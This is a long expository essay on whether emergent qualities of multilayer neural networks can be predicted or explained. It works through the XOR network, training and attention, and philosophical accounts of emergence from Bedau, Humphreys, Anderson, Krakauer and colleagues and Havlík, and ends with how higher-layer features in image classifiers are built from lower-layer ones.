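# Emergence in multilayer neural networks: whether new qualities can be anticipated or explained

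## What a multilayer network computes and what one may want to know about it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units, usually arranged in layers, each of which turns a list of numbers into a single number. Such networks classify images, translate between languages and write computer programs. Engineers choose how to arrange the units and what arithmetic each one performs, but the abilities come from training, which adjusts the network's numerical settings until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The trained network has qualities that no single unit has. Philosophers and scientists call the appearance of such qualities in a whole *emergence*, though they disagree about what should count as emergence.

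Networks are an unusual test case for emergence because their parts are fully understood. Someone who fails to understand a brain or a storm can always blame gaps in what science knows about its parts. Havlík (2025) points out in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that every artificial neuron follows simple mathematical rules, yet it is practically impossible to predict which abilities will appear as networks grow. (LLMs are large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots.) How far this holds depends a good deal on what one is trying to predict.

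### Units and layers

A unit, or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $f$ to the sum:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) works through a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and bias 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.87. In this example, $f$ is the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and it maps 0.87 to 0.70. A simpler and more common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

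A layer is a set of units that all receive the same inputs. If the weights of layer $l$ form a matrix $W_l$, with one row per unit, and the biases form a vector $b_l$, then the whole layer computes

$$h_l = f(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l)$$

where $h_{l-1}$ is the output of the layer below and $h_0$ is the input to the network. Layers between the input and the final output are hidden layers. One run from input to output, with the weights held fixed, is a forward pass. For a plain network that is the entire computation; a network with a hundred layers repeats the same line a hundred times with different numbers in $W$ and $b$.

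The function $f$ looks like a minor detail in this formula, but everything depends on it. Suppose one leaves it out. Two layers then compute

$$h_2 = W_2(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2W_1)x + (W_2b_1 + b_2)$$

The product $W_2W_1$ is a single matrix and the second bracket is a single vector, so one layer with those values computes the same function as the two layers. Further layers can be combined in the same way, so without a nonlinear $f$, a deep network can't compute anything that a single layer can't.

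### The exclusive-or network

With a nonlinear $f$, three units in two layers are enough to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which no unit in the first layer could compute. XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Let $f$ be the step function, so that $\text{step}(z)$ is 1 when $z$ is 0 or more and 0 otherwise.

Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of this kind cannot compute XOR. The following short argument is adapted from lecture slides by Mukund (2026). When $x_2$ is 0, XOR rises from 0 to 1 as $x_1$ does. The step function never falls when its input rises, so the weight on $x_1$ must be positive. When $x_2$ is 1, XOR falls from 1 to 0 as $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1, so the same weight must also be negative, which is impossible. According to *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of an online textbook, a single unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions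 of two binary inputs. The two exceptions are XOR and its complement.

Another chapter of that textbook, *Breaking Through*, contains a network that gets round the problem with two hidden units and one output unit:

$$h_1 = \text{step}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5)$$
$$h_2 = \text{step}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$$
$$y = \text{step}(h_1 - h_2 - 0.5)$$

The first hidden unit gives 1 when at least one input is 1, and the second gives 1 only when both are. When both inputs are 0, the hidden sums are negative (−0.5 and −1.5), so both hidden units give 0, and the output unit's sum is −0.5, which gives 0. When exactly one input is 1, the inputs add up to 1, so the hidden sums are 0.5 and −0.5. The hidden units then give 1 and 0, and the output unit's sum is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives 1. When both inputs are 1, the hidden sums are 1.5 and 0.5, so both hidden units give 1, and the output unit's sum is 1 − 1 − 0.5 =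 −0.5, which gives 0.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - h_2 - 0.5$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The output unit computes "the first but not the second" from its *own* two inputs, which is one of the 14 easy functions. It cannot compute XOR by itself, since it is a step unit like the others and the impossibility proof applies to it too. Its output equals XOR of the original inputs only because the hidden layer sends (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point, $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$. Jurafsky and Martin, who work through a close relative of this network, describe the hidden layer as forming a new representation of the input, in which a single straight line separates the two classes. The quality of responding to exactly one input out of two therefore belongs to the output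 unit *in its place in this network*. Neither hidden unit has it, and the output unit would lose it if it were wired directly to the raw inputs. Removing the step function from the hidden units also destroys it, because the final sum becomes $(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5) - (x_1 + x_2 - 1.5) - 0.5$, which is 0.5 whatever the inputs are.

The second layer of the XOR network has a quality that the first layer lacks, but anyone with the six weights and three biases can derive that quality and say in a sentence why it is there. The network is therefore a counterexample to an inference people often make, from "no part has this quality" to "nobody can understand where it comes from". If large networks are hard to understand, it can't be only because their higher layers do what their lower layers cannot.

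### Training, language models and attention

One obvious difference is that a person chose the weights of the XOR network, knowing in advance which function they should produce. For recognising a face or continuing a sentence, nobody can write down the function, let alone the weights. Training finds weights from examples instead. It starts from small random values and uses a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the output layer and calculates, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

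$$w \leftarrow w - \epsilon \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\epsilon$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step, and the procedure repeats this a great many times. (The step function is no use here. It is flat everywhere except at its jump, so the slope is 0 and the weights would never move, which is one reason why practitioners use functions like ReLU.) Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, draw attention to a feature of this formula that is easy to miss: the slope for one weight depends on the current values of potentially all the others, so each update changes the conditions for the next.

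A language model is a network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. It produces text by adding a predicted token to the end and running again. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design whose distinctive component is attention. At each position in the text the network holds a vector, and attention replaces that vector with a weighted sum over the current and earlier positions:

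$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a vector derived from position $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share that position $j$ contributes to position $i$. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At "it", the shares for "chicken" and "road" are both high, since the pronoun could still refer to either. Training fixes the weights in $W_l$, but the network calculates the shares afresh for each text by comparing vectors for similarity. The matrices that produce those vectors are ordinary trained weights. A transformer block combines attention with a small two-layer network of the kind described above, and a model may stack from 12 to 96 or more such blocks. The calculation is longer than in the XOR network, but no single step is harder to follow.

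### Three things one may want to know

People who ask whether anyone can know what a network will do may be asking different questions, and an answer to one can be useless for another.

The simplest thing one may want to know about a network is *its output for one input*, which a forward pass always supplies. Havlík notes that a network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic, so it gives the same output every time for the same input. Chatbots vary their answers because the software around the network draws the next token at random from the probabilities that the network outputs, and small rounding differences in the hardware can add some variation. Whether anyone could get the output faster than by a forward pass is a separate question.

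A user or a regulator usually cares more about *the behaviour over all inputs*, such as whether a model ever gives instructions for making a poison, or whether it adds correctly in general. For the XOR network, the table above shows this for inputs of 0 and 1. If the inputs can be any numbers, the formulas imply that the network gives 1 exactly when $x_1 + x_2$ is at least 0.5 and less than 1.5. This one-line description is complete and covers infinitely many cases. For a language model, a table would be too large to write out, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different texts of twenty tokens. Knowing how the model behaves on all of them requires something like the one-line description, and it is not obvious that one exists.

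This difficulty is much older than modern networks. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, mentions a small programme on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies alone to predict the answer to any number not yet tried. Trying them all at that speed would take more than 500 million years. Someone with the text of the programme, however, could work out any particular answer by hand. Researchers studying a trained network are typically in a similar position because they have every weight, but how much this helps them understand the network's behaviour as a whole is an open question.

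Both of these requests require a finished network, but one may also want to know *what a training run will produce* before it has finished or even begun. In the XOR example, Jurafsky and Martin's version of the network uses ReLU units and agrees with the step version on all four rows of the table, but for the inputs 0.25 and 0 it gives 0.25 where the step version gives 0. The four examples therefore do not settle which function a network will compute between them. That also depends on, among other things, the choice of $f$, the number of units, and the random starting weights, which a number called the seed determines. Stein and Raidl observe that researchers can have the algorithm, the data, the settings and the code, and still find it very difficult to anticipate even roughly how a given way of drawing the starting weights will affect training. Havlík cites a 2021 finding by Summers and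 Dinneen that changing one starting weight by about $10^{-10}$ can have the same effect as drawing all the starting weights anew. This is strong evidence against predicting the exact weights, but much weaker evidence against predicting qualities, because a quality might appear for nearly every seed even though the weights behind it differ each time.

### Anticipating and explaining

Anticipating a quality means predicting that a network will have it before anyone has observed it, while explaining it means showing how it comes about once it is known. In the XOR network, the account that explains the output would also have allowed someone to predict it. In other networks, either can happen without the other. Someone who trains a network on a million labelled photographs of cats can be fairly confident that it will recognise cats, but may have no idea how its weights produce this ability. An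 ability may also surprise everyone and then be completely explained a year later.

Turing's paper discusses an objection that goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. One variant of the objection holds that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. Turing replies that "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency", mostly because he calculates in a hurry or not at all. He argues that the objection rests on the false assumption that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at the same moment. People who know a machine's rules may still have a great deal to learn by working out what follows from them. Such surprises can still be fully explained afterwards. Turing's own came from careless assumptions,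 such as supposing that two voltages must be equal, and a more careful calculation would have prevented them.

Later in the paper, Turing proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments, instead of programming an adult mind directly. Someone who uses a machine for ordinary computation aims for a clear mental picture of its state at each moment, but Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be often "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He thought the teacher might still be able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent, and so could anticipate what it would do without being able to explain it. His claims about teaching were mostly conjecture. He had tried to teach one such machine and judged the method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

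## What it means to call a quality of a network emergent

Definitions of emergence are meant to reconcile two features that seem to conflict. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) observes that emergent phenomena arise from underlying processes but are in some way autonomous from them. A tornado, for example, consists entirely of air and water molecules, yet it seems to follow its own course. Definitions differ mainly in how they define this autonomy, and a quality of a network can be emergent under one but not another.

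On the most permissive view, a property is autonomous if only a whole can have it. Bedau (2002), in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, calls this nominal emergence. For example, a cup of water can be transparent, but a single molecule can't. Being a circle is also nominally emergent, because a single point has no shape. But anyone who knows that a figure's points are all the same distance from one centre can immediately derive that it is a circle, and philosophers traditionally call such properties merely resultant. Similarly, only the whole XOR network computes XOR, and this can be derived in a few lines. An image classifier's ability to recognise cats and the pressure of a gas also belong only to wholes. A stricter definition is useful to the extent that it separates cases like these.

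### Strong emergence

A property is strongly emergent if nobody could derive it from the parts even in principle. The philosopher David Chalmers defines it this way in *Varieties of Emergence* and traces the notion to the "British emergentists" of the 1920s. Bedau discusses a more specific version by Timothy O'Connor, in which an object's property is emergent if it supervenes on the properties of the parts (it cannot differ unless something about the parts differs), none of the parts has it, it is distinct from any structural property of the object, and it has a direct "downward" influence on how the parts behave.

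In a network, such an influence would mean that the activity of the whole network made some unit produce an output other than the one its inputs, weights and bias determine. The computer uses nothing else to calculate a unit's output, so no behaviour of a network of any size is strongly emergent. Similarly, physicists do not need to correct the laws of motion for a gas's molecules to account for the gas's temperature. This argument does not apply to conscious experience, the usual candidate for strong emergence, because conscious experience is not a behaviour.

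Bedau complains more generally that strong emergence is "uncomfortably like magic", and that its defenders in 1997 were still citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of them about 25 years old. Their reliance on these papers is weak evidence against strong emergence, but it suggests that scientists had found little use for the idea.

### Weak emergence

Bedau instead locates the autonomy in how a large-scale state is derived. He considers a system whose parts change state according to a rule, which he calls the microdynamic. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive it from the microdynamic and the system's external conditions, *but only by simulation*, which means applying the rule to all the parts step by step. For a closed system with a deterministic rule, the only external condition is the starting state.

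His main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. A living cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows wildly, and Bedau asks whether it will grow forever. It settles after 1,103 steps into a stable state that fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. The way to find this out is to run the game, so the end of the pattern's growth is weakly emergent. Bedau contrasts this with a rule he calls Spreading Life, under which a dead cell comes to life when it touches a living one and then never dies. Anyone can see that a single living cell will become a steadily growing square, and nothing in that system is weakly emergent.

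Whether a property is weakly emergent depends on whether a shorter derivation exists, not on whether anyone has found one. Discovering one changes only what people think is weakly emergent, and even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps if no shorter derivation existed. Weak emergence is therefore a fact about the system rather than its observers, but it is hard to establish because proving it requires showing that no short derivation exists, and a single one is enough to refute the claim. In 1997 Bedau wrote only that "as far as anyone knows" the R pentomino had to be run. He later added that derivability comes in degrees, and that some properties can be derived in principle by a short cut that is too long to use in practice.

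Chalmers uses the same term much more loosely, calling a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. The voltages that surprised Turing would arguably qualify.

The XOR network fails Bedau's test, because the one-line description of its behaviour follows from the formulas without running any case.

Gas pressure also has a short derivation, at least for a simple gas whose molecules rarely interact. A molecule of mass $m$ that travels between two walls a distance $L$ apart, at speed $v_x$, hits one of them every $2L/v_x$ seconds. Each hit transfers a momentum of $2mv_x$, so the average force is $mv_x^2/L$. Adding this up over all the molecules, and assuming that they move equally in all three directions, gives

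$$PV = \tfrac{2}{3}E$$

where $P$ is the pressure, $V$ the volume and $E$ the total energy of motion. Temperature is proportional to the average energy per molecule. In a sealed, insulated box $E$ stays constant, so one can state the pressure and temperature a year ahead without following a single molecule.

The weak point is the assumption about the directions in which molecules move. It does not follow from the laws of motion, since all the molecules could in principle fly the same way. It is in effect a claim about which states are typical. Havlík notes that philosophers still dispute whether the laws of heat follow from the mechanics of particles, because the supposed derivations draw on large-scale experiments and approximations. Even so, nobody has to simulate the gas to work out how it behaves.

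Bedau's definition is harder to apply to the image classifier. The label the classifier gives to one photograph follows from a forward pass, which is a simulation in Bedau's sense. Whether the label could be derived in a shorter way is disputed. The classifier's ability to recognise cats covers all photographs, including ones nobody has taken. Bedau extends his definition to such cases by calling a law weakly emergent if it can be derived only through simulations from many different starting points. Testing a classifier on 10,000 photographs is such a set of simulations, but it only gives an estimate of the accuracy.

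Such an estimate may be very reliable. Bedau describes a variant of the Game of Life in which both birth and survival require exactly three living neighbours. Every random starting pattern soon collapses into a few stable or blinking remnants, and someone who has watched a handful of runs can confidently predict the same for the next one. Bedau still counts the outcome as weakly emergent, because this knowledge comes from observation and not from the rule. A weakly emergent quality can therefore be easy to anticipate, so a network's ability to recognise cats could be weakly emergent without surprising anyone.

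### Berenstain's condition

A definition that mentions only the difficulty of derivation seems to let in too much. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, points out that a system like the Game of Life can pass from one patternless state to another, and that simulation may be the only way to find the exact arrangement of cells. Bedau would have to call that arrangement weakly emergent, although there is no pattern in it to explain. Berenstain therefore adds that the large-scale state must be *algorithmically compressible*, which means that some description of it is shorter than a cell-by-cell list. The example is a grid of 144 cells, 28 of them black, which one can describe as white except for 28 listed cells. (Berenstain counts entries. Counted in bits, each position on the list takes about seven, so that particular list is longer than the 144 bits of the full grid, though a cleverer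 code needs only a little over 100.)

An untrained network with random weights shows why the extra condition might be useful. Its output for a photograph may be as hard to derive as a trained network's, but nobody would say it has an emergent ability.

Taken literally, however, compressibility doesn't exclude it. Any state that grew from a small pattern in the Game of Life can be described briefly by giving the rule, the starting pattern and the number of steps. Similarly, the weights of a network, random or trained, describe its outputs for all possible photographs far more briefly than a table could. Berenstain also draws on the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, who require a real pattern to be *projectible*, meaning that it extends reliably to cases not yet observed. For networks, this requirement matters more than compressibility. The statement that a trained network outputs "cat"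 when shown a cat holds for new photographs, and no comparable statement is likely to hold for the random network.

Berenstain also tries to answer Jessica Wilson, who objects that being hard to derive concerns what people can know, and is compatible with the whole being nothing over and above its parts. Berenstain replies that limits on derivation need not be human limits. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no consistent set of axioms that an algorithm can list yields every truth of arithmetic, and this holds for any reasoner. The exchange matters little for networks, because nobody doubts that a trained network's abilities consist of arithmetic. It remains uncertain how short an account of that arithmetic could be.

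### Humphreys's three kinds

Humphreys's *Computational and Conceptual Emergence* distinguishes ontological emergence, which concerns what exists, from inferential emergence, which concerns what we can deduce, and conceptual emergence, which concerns the ideas we need to describe what exists. It classes weak emergence as a computational form of inferential emergence.

In *Emergence*, a review of Humphreys's book, Yates (2018) explains Humphreys's unusual account of ontological emergence. It occurs when the basic entities of a theory change their essential properties through interaction, and no deeper theory accounts for the change. A likely case is the decay of a muon, a particle with no known parts, into an electron and two neutrinos. Rational people also behave quite differently in a mob, but Humphreys expects that neuroscience could explain how they change, so a mob would probably not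 qualify.

Units don't change during a forward pass, but their weights change during training. Each weight's change can depend on all the other weights, so training somewhat resembles the mob. But the gradient formula accounts for all these changes, so by Humphreys's standard nothing ontologically new appears in training either.

Conceptual emergence fits networks better. It occurs when people must introduce a new representation of a phenomenon to understand it or describe it effectively. Temperature is a fair example, since a list of particles' positions and velocities does not include it, though one can define it from them. For the XOR network, the new terms are "at least one" and "both", and one can understand the network without them.

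Humphreys applies the idea to image classifiers in *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, a post on The Brains Blog. Researchers had projected the activity of successive layers back onto pixels and found that the first layer represented edges and the next represented combinations of edges. Each layer had seemed to introduce something new, but Humphreys thought that seeing how the later representations were built from the earlier ones undermined the impression that anything was emerging. He left open whether the projected images were partly a product of the method. On this account, emergence in a classifier can fade as researchers learn more, whereas learning more doesn't change whether something is emergent in Bedau's sense.

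### Anderson's "more is different"

Scientists who call networks emergent often have in mind *More Is Different*, an essay by the physicist Anderson (1972). Anderson accepts what he calls the reductionist hypothesis, that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter. But he denies that it implies a "constructionist" hypothesis, that a person could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. He argues that "entirely new properties appear" at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other.

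His central example is symmetry. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at its tip, and the laws of quantum mechanics apply equally to the pyramid and its mirror image. In keeping with this symmetry, the molecule turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of that rate, and nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, doing it at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms stays as it is. It lacks the symmetry of the laws that govern it, and in the limit of very large systems this loss of symmetry becomes mathematically sharp. Superconductivity is a more dramatic case of such *broken symmetry*, and physicists had all the laws needed to explain it 30 years before anyone did.

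Anderson explicitly sets gases aside because they are *more* symmetric than crystals. Pressure and temperature are therefore poor illustrations of his mechanism, though people often mention them alongside his slogan. The XOR network has no large-system limit and is easy to construct from its parts. An image classifier resembles Anderson's cases in one respect, since knowing what a unit does gives little help in working out what millions of them will do together. But Anderson thought this difficulty applied only to building up from the parts, which he called "all but impossible". He thought that taking a known whole apart could be "fruitful in all kinds of ways".

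### Emergence as a description that leaves out the parts

*Large Language Models and Emergence*, by the complexity scientists Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), gives the most demanding recent account of emergence in networks. It treats a coarse-graining that still allows prediction as the minimum sign of emergence. Coarse-graining replaces many detailed variables with a few summary ones, and a set of laws in those variables that works without the underlying detail is an *effective theory*. For example, predicting a flow of water molecule by molecule would require tracking every molecule's position and momentum. Fluid dynamics instead uses bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, and once these are known, the details of individual molecules add nothing useful.

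A gas is a clear case of emergence on this account. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) explains that its temperature becomes well defined as the number of molecules $N$ grows, because random fluctuations shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The fluctuations are roughly 10 per cent for a hundred molecules and one part in a hundred billion for $10^{22}$. The change is gradual, and Krakauer and colleagues stress that emergence need not be abrupt.

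They list five conditions, of which "at least some" should hold:

- *Scaling*: adding more generic components leads to a new internal organisation with a new and shorter description.
- *Criticality*: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation again allows a new description.
- *Compression*: the system uses compressed internal representations to become more accurate or efficient.
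- *Novel bases*: an internal "alphabet" appears in which the system encodes regularities.
- *Generalisation*: abilities that arose from one task help with different ones.

The XOR network arguably meets the condition on compression, because its hidden layer sends two different inputs to one point and the output unit relies on this. It also has a coarse-grained description, since the sum of the inputs is enough to predict the output. Krakauer and colleagues anticipate such cases. They write that every engineered system has to make microscopic details irrelevant, but because someone designed the large-scale behaviour, people rarely call such systems emergent.

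A further distinction, between "knowledge-out" and "knowledge-in" systems, is meant to cover trained networks. In knowledge-out systems, such as crystals, complex structure comes from many simple, nearly identical parts that follow simple rules. In knowledge-in systems, such as organisms, economies and language models, it comes from a complex environment, and adaptation has adjusted each part individually. Krakauer and colleagues accept that knowledge-in systems can show emergence, and their examples include flocks of birds. But they ask for more evidence in such cases, because anything the system does may simply have been put into it. Researchers have to identify both the large-scale property and the small-scale mechanism that produces it.

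They find that most claims about language models don't meet this standard. The claims usually rest on test scores, which don't measure whether the network has reorganised internally. An abrupt improvement isn't enough to show emergence, since nobody calls it emergence when a program starts working because someone added the last missing loop. The training data are typically unknown, so an apparently new ability may come from memorised examples or from shortcuts that fail elsewhere. If text already contains a fairly complete description of the world, a model could also match that description piece by piece without forming any coarse-grained picture of its own.

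The best candidates that Krakauer and colleagues offer come from studies of networks' internal workings. One is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, although researchers had not given it one. Krakauer and colleagues consider this a possible case of compression, but they note that another study found something closer to a large "bag of heuristics", and they think there is only weak evidence that the network uses its board representation to choose legal moves. They are more impressed by unpublished work in which Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard found that a change in an image network's errors as it grows coincides with a change in the statistical structure of its weights. The error curve alone would not establish emergence, since ordinary linear regression can also produce errors that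 fall, rise and fall again.

This standard of evidence is reasonable but incomplete. Krakauer and colleagues write that one would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it in. Training produces everything a network can do, so applying this criterion requires a way to tell programmed abilities from emergent ones, and they give no measure for it. They also do not say how short the new description has to be. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) surveys several measures proposed by others, including one by Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi that compares how much "effective information" a causal model carries before and after coarse-graining. In some systems the coarse model carries more. The survey describes the question of what emergence is as unresolved.

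Bedau's account nearly contradicts that of Krakauer and colleagues on what emergence implies for understanding. Bedau calls a quality emergent when there is no short way to derive it, whereas Krakauer and colleagues call it emergent when there is a short description that works. Someone who says that a language model is hard to understand *because* its abilities are emergent needs something like Bedau's sense, since emergence in the other sense would make the model easier to understand. Both kinds of emergence can occur in one system. In the Game of Life, a glider, which is a pattern of five living cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps as long as nothing gets in its way, and this law does not describe individual cells. Under the same rule, the fate of the R pentomino had to be found by simulation.

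### Two looser uses in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers often mean something simpler. Wei and colleagues, whose 2022 paper popularized the term for language models, call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Other researchers call an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model for it. Whether the measured jumps in ability between smaller and larger models are real, and whether anyone can forecast them, is a separate controversy.

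Neither use refers to anything inside the network. Havlík objects that comparing sizes makes emergence depend on which models people have built. If researchers had only ever trained very large models, they would have had no small ones for comparison, and the same abilities would not have counted as emergent. "Not explicitly trained for" has a different weakness. Developers train a language model to predict the next token, not explicitly to add, but its training text contains many sums, and predicting the token after "12 + 7 =" is addition.

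The verdicts on the three test cases are quite different depending on the definition:

| Notion | XOR network | Classifier recognising cats | Pressure and temperature of a gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong emergence | No | No | No |
| Weak emergence (Bedau, Berenstain) | No, a one-line derivation exists | Unsettled, no short derivation known | No, if the motion is typical |
| Conceptual emergence (Humphreys) | Hardly | Yes, but less so once the layers are understood | Yes |
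| Broken symmetry (Anderson) | No | Not shown | No |
| Predictive coarse-graining (Krakauer and colleagues) | Yes, but by design | Unsettled | Yes |
| Absent when small, present when large | Yes, with one unit against three | Depends on the sizes compared | Yes, but gradually |
| Not explicitly trained for | No | No | Does not apply |

OthelloGPT and XOR show how the two looser uses of "emergent" differ. OthelloGPT's representation of the board is emergent in the sense that nobody trained the network to form one, but the researchers did not compare small models with large ones, so they did not show that it emerges with scale. The ability to compute XOR does emerge with scale, since a slightly larger network can learn it and a single unit cannot, however long it is trained. It is not emergent in the first sense, because the larger network learns it from examples of exactly that task.

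### Havlík's argument

The idea that networks have emergent abilities is much older than language models. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield asked whether the computing ability of large collections of neurons might arise partly spontaneously from interactions among many simple neurons, much as magnetic domains arise from interactions among many atoms. His network stores patterns in the connections between its units. When it starts from a damaged version of a stored pattern, the units switch one another on and off until the network settles, ideally into the original. Hopfield suggested that the stability of such memories was a collective property that no unit has by itself. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* recounts how physicists have since calculated much about such networks from their parts, including their storage capacity.

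Havlík cites Hopfield as a forerunner but draws a stronger conclusion. He argues that there is no analytical way to derive a model's abilities from the behaviour of its individual neurons, to derive that behaviour from the abilities, or to predict unambiguously from the training data what the model will learn. He concludes that the two levels are irreducible to each other and that the abilities are emergent. The strength of the argument depends on whether he means that these steps are impossible or that nobody has managed them yet, and he moves between the two. In one passage, he calls predicting a model's abilities "very difficult and probably impossible". In another, he says there is no satisfactory way to deduce its ability to generalise from a description of every neuron, "in principle and even more so in practice".

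*From units to abilities.* If knowing each neuron means knowing its arithmetic but not how the neurons are connected, the premise is trivially true, even of the XOR network. If it includes the connections, the XOR network is a counterexample, so the premise can only concern large networks. It fairly describes current practice with those. To show that deriving a large network's abilities is impossible, Havlík would have to prove that no short derivation exists. He instead offers an analogy with cellular automata, which he introduces as hypothetical. He also cites the extreme sensitivity of training to its starting weights, but this affects which weights training produces, not what one can derive from them afterwards. The claim of impossibility would be refuted if someone derived one substantial ability from the weights of a large trained network, and the derivation held for all inputs of some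 kind, not just tested ones. Researchers have produced such derivations for some small networks.

"Impossible" is the correct word for inferring a network's units from its abilities, but the reason has little to do with emergence. Swapping the two hidden units of the XOR network, together with their connections, leaves its outputs unchanged, and so does doubling every weight and bias. No one can tell from the function alone which version is in use, just as no one can tell from a total of 7 whether someone added 3 and 4 or 5 and 2. Refuting the premise in this form would require a proof that an ability determines the weights, and the XOR network is already a counterexample to that as a general claim. Havlík also seems to mean something weaker, that one cannot determine which neurons will become active when the model detects something. This weaker claim is about what researchers have managed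 so far, and a method that correctly identified the units behind an ability before anyone recorded their activity would be evidence against it. Havlík also differs here from Anderson, who expected analysis of a known whole to succeed even where synthesis fails.

*From data to abilities.* The word "unambiguously" makes this premise easy to defend, since a large data set leaves many functions open, just as the four examples of XOR do. The data, the algorithm and the seed together fix the result in principle, but the only known general way to obtain it is to run the training. This doesn't rule out rougher predictions, like the one about the network trained on photographs of cats. To refute a more interesting version of the premise, someone would have to use the data and the training settings to predict an ability that nobody had built into the labels, and be right for nearly every seed. Havlík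 adds that one cannot infer from an ability which data it came from. This is another case of many causes having the same effect.

Havlík can still conclude that the abilities are emergent even if all three premises hold only for the present, because he has a second argument. He holds that a property is emergent when the parts of a system produce it together and none of them has it. Networks obviously meet this condition, and it doesn't depend on what anyone can derive. But the condition is very close to the one for nominal emergence, which circles and the XOR network also meet, so it gives no reason to expect that an ability will resist explanation.

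## How features at higher layers are built from features at lower ones

According to the usual account of image classifiers, each layer combines the features of the layer below into more abstract ones. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents by one unit or by a direction in a layer's activity, which is a weighted combination of units. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz 2023) describes this account for a network that classifies animals. The first layers detect colours and textures, the middle layers combine them into eyes, ears and fur, and the final layer combines those into cats, dogs and cows. Räz calls such features emergent because nobody hard-wires them and they do not correspond to the labels. If this account is correct, a classifier is a much larger version of the XOR network, and one could in principle trace its ability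 to recognise cats through the layers to the pixels.

### From pixels to edges

Anyone can check the lowest step by hand. Classifiers of this kind are usually convolutional networks, in which each unit receives only a small patch of the layer below, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the image. In a simple example, the patch is three by three pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the unit's weights are −1 for the left column, 0 for the middle column and 1 for the right column. A patch that is black on the left and white on the right gives a sum of 3. A uniform patch gives 0 at any brightness, and a patch that is white on the left and black on the right gives −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. The unit therefore responds to vertical edges with the dark side on the left. A unit in the next layer could add this output to that of a similar detector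 for horizontal edges and subtract 3. Neither edge alone would bring the sum above 0, so the unit would respond only where both occur, such as at a corner.

Weights in higher layers don't apply directly to pixels. A unit in the fifth layer has weights on units in the fourth, and a person can learn very little from these weights unless they already know what the fourth-layer units respond to. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published a way to see what a higher-layer unit responds to. They kept the activity of one unit, set the rest of its layer to zero, and passed the result backwards through the same weights to the pixels. This produced a picture of whatever in the photograph had activated the unit.

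Humphreys's post on The Brains Blog compares a hidden layer to a sinogram, the raw record that a CT scanner makes. Expert radiographers can apparently read some sinograms by eye, but most people need a computer to apply the inverse Radon transform, which turns the sinogram into an ordinary picture. Humphreys calls a representation *implicit* if it takes a transformation to identify what it refers to, and *opaque* if people can't interpret it as it stands. Hidden layers are both, and Zeiler and Fergus's method was meant to make them explicit and transparent.

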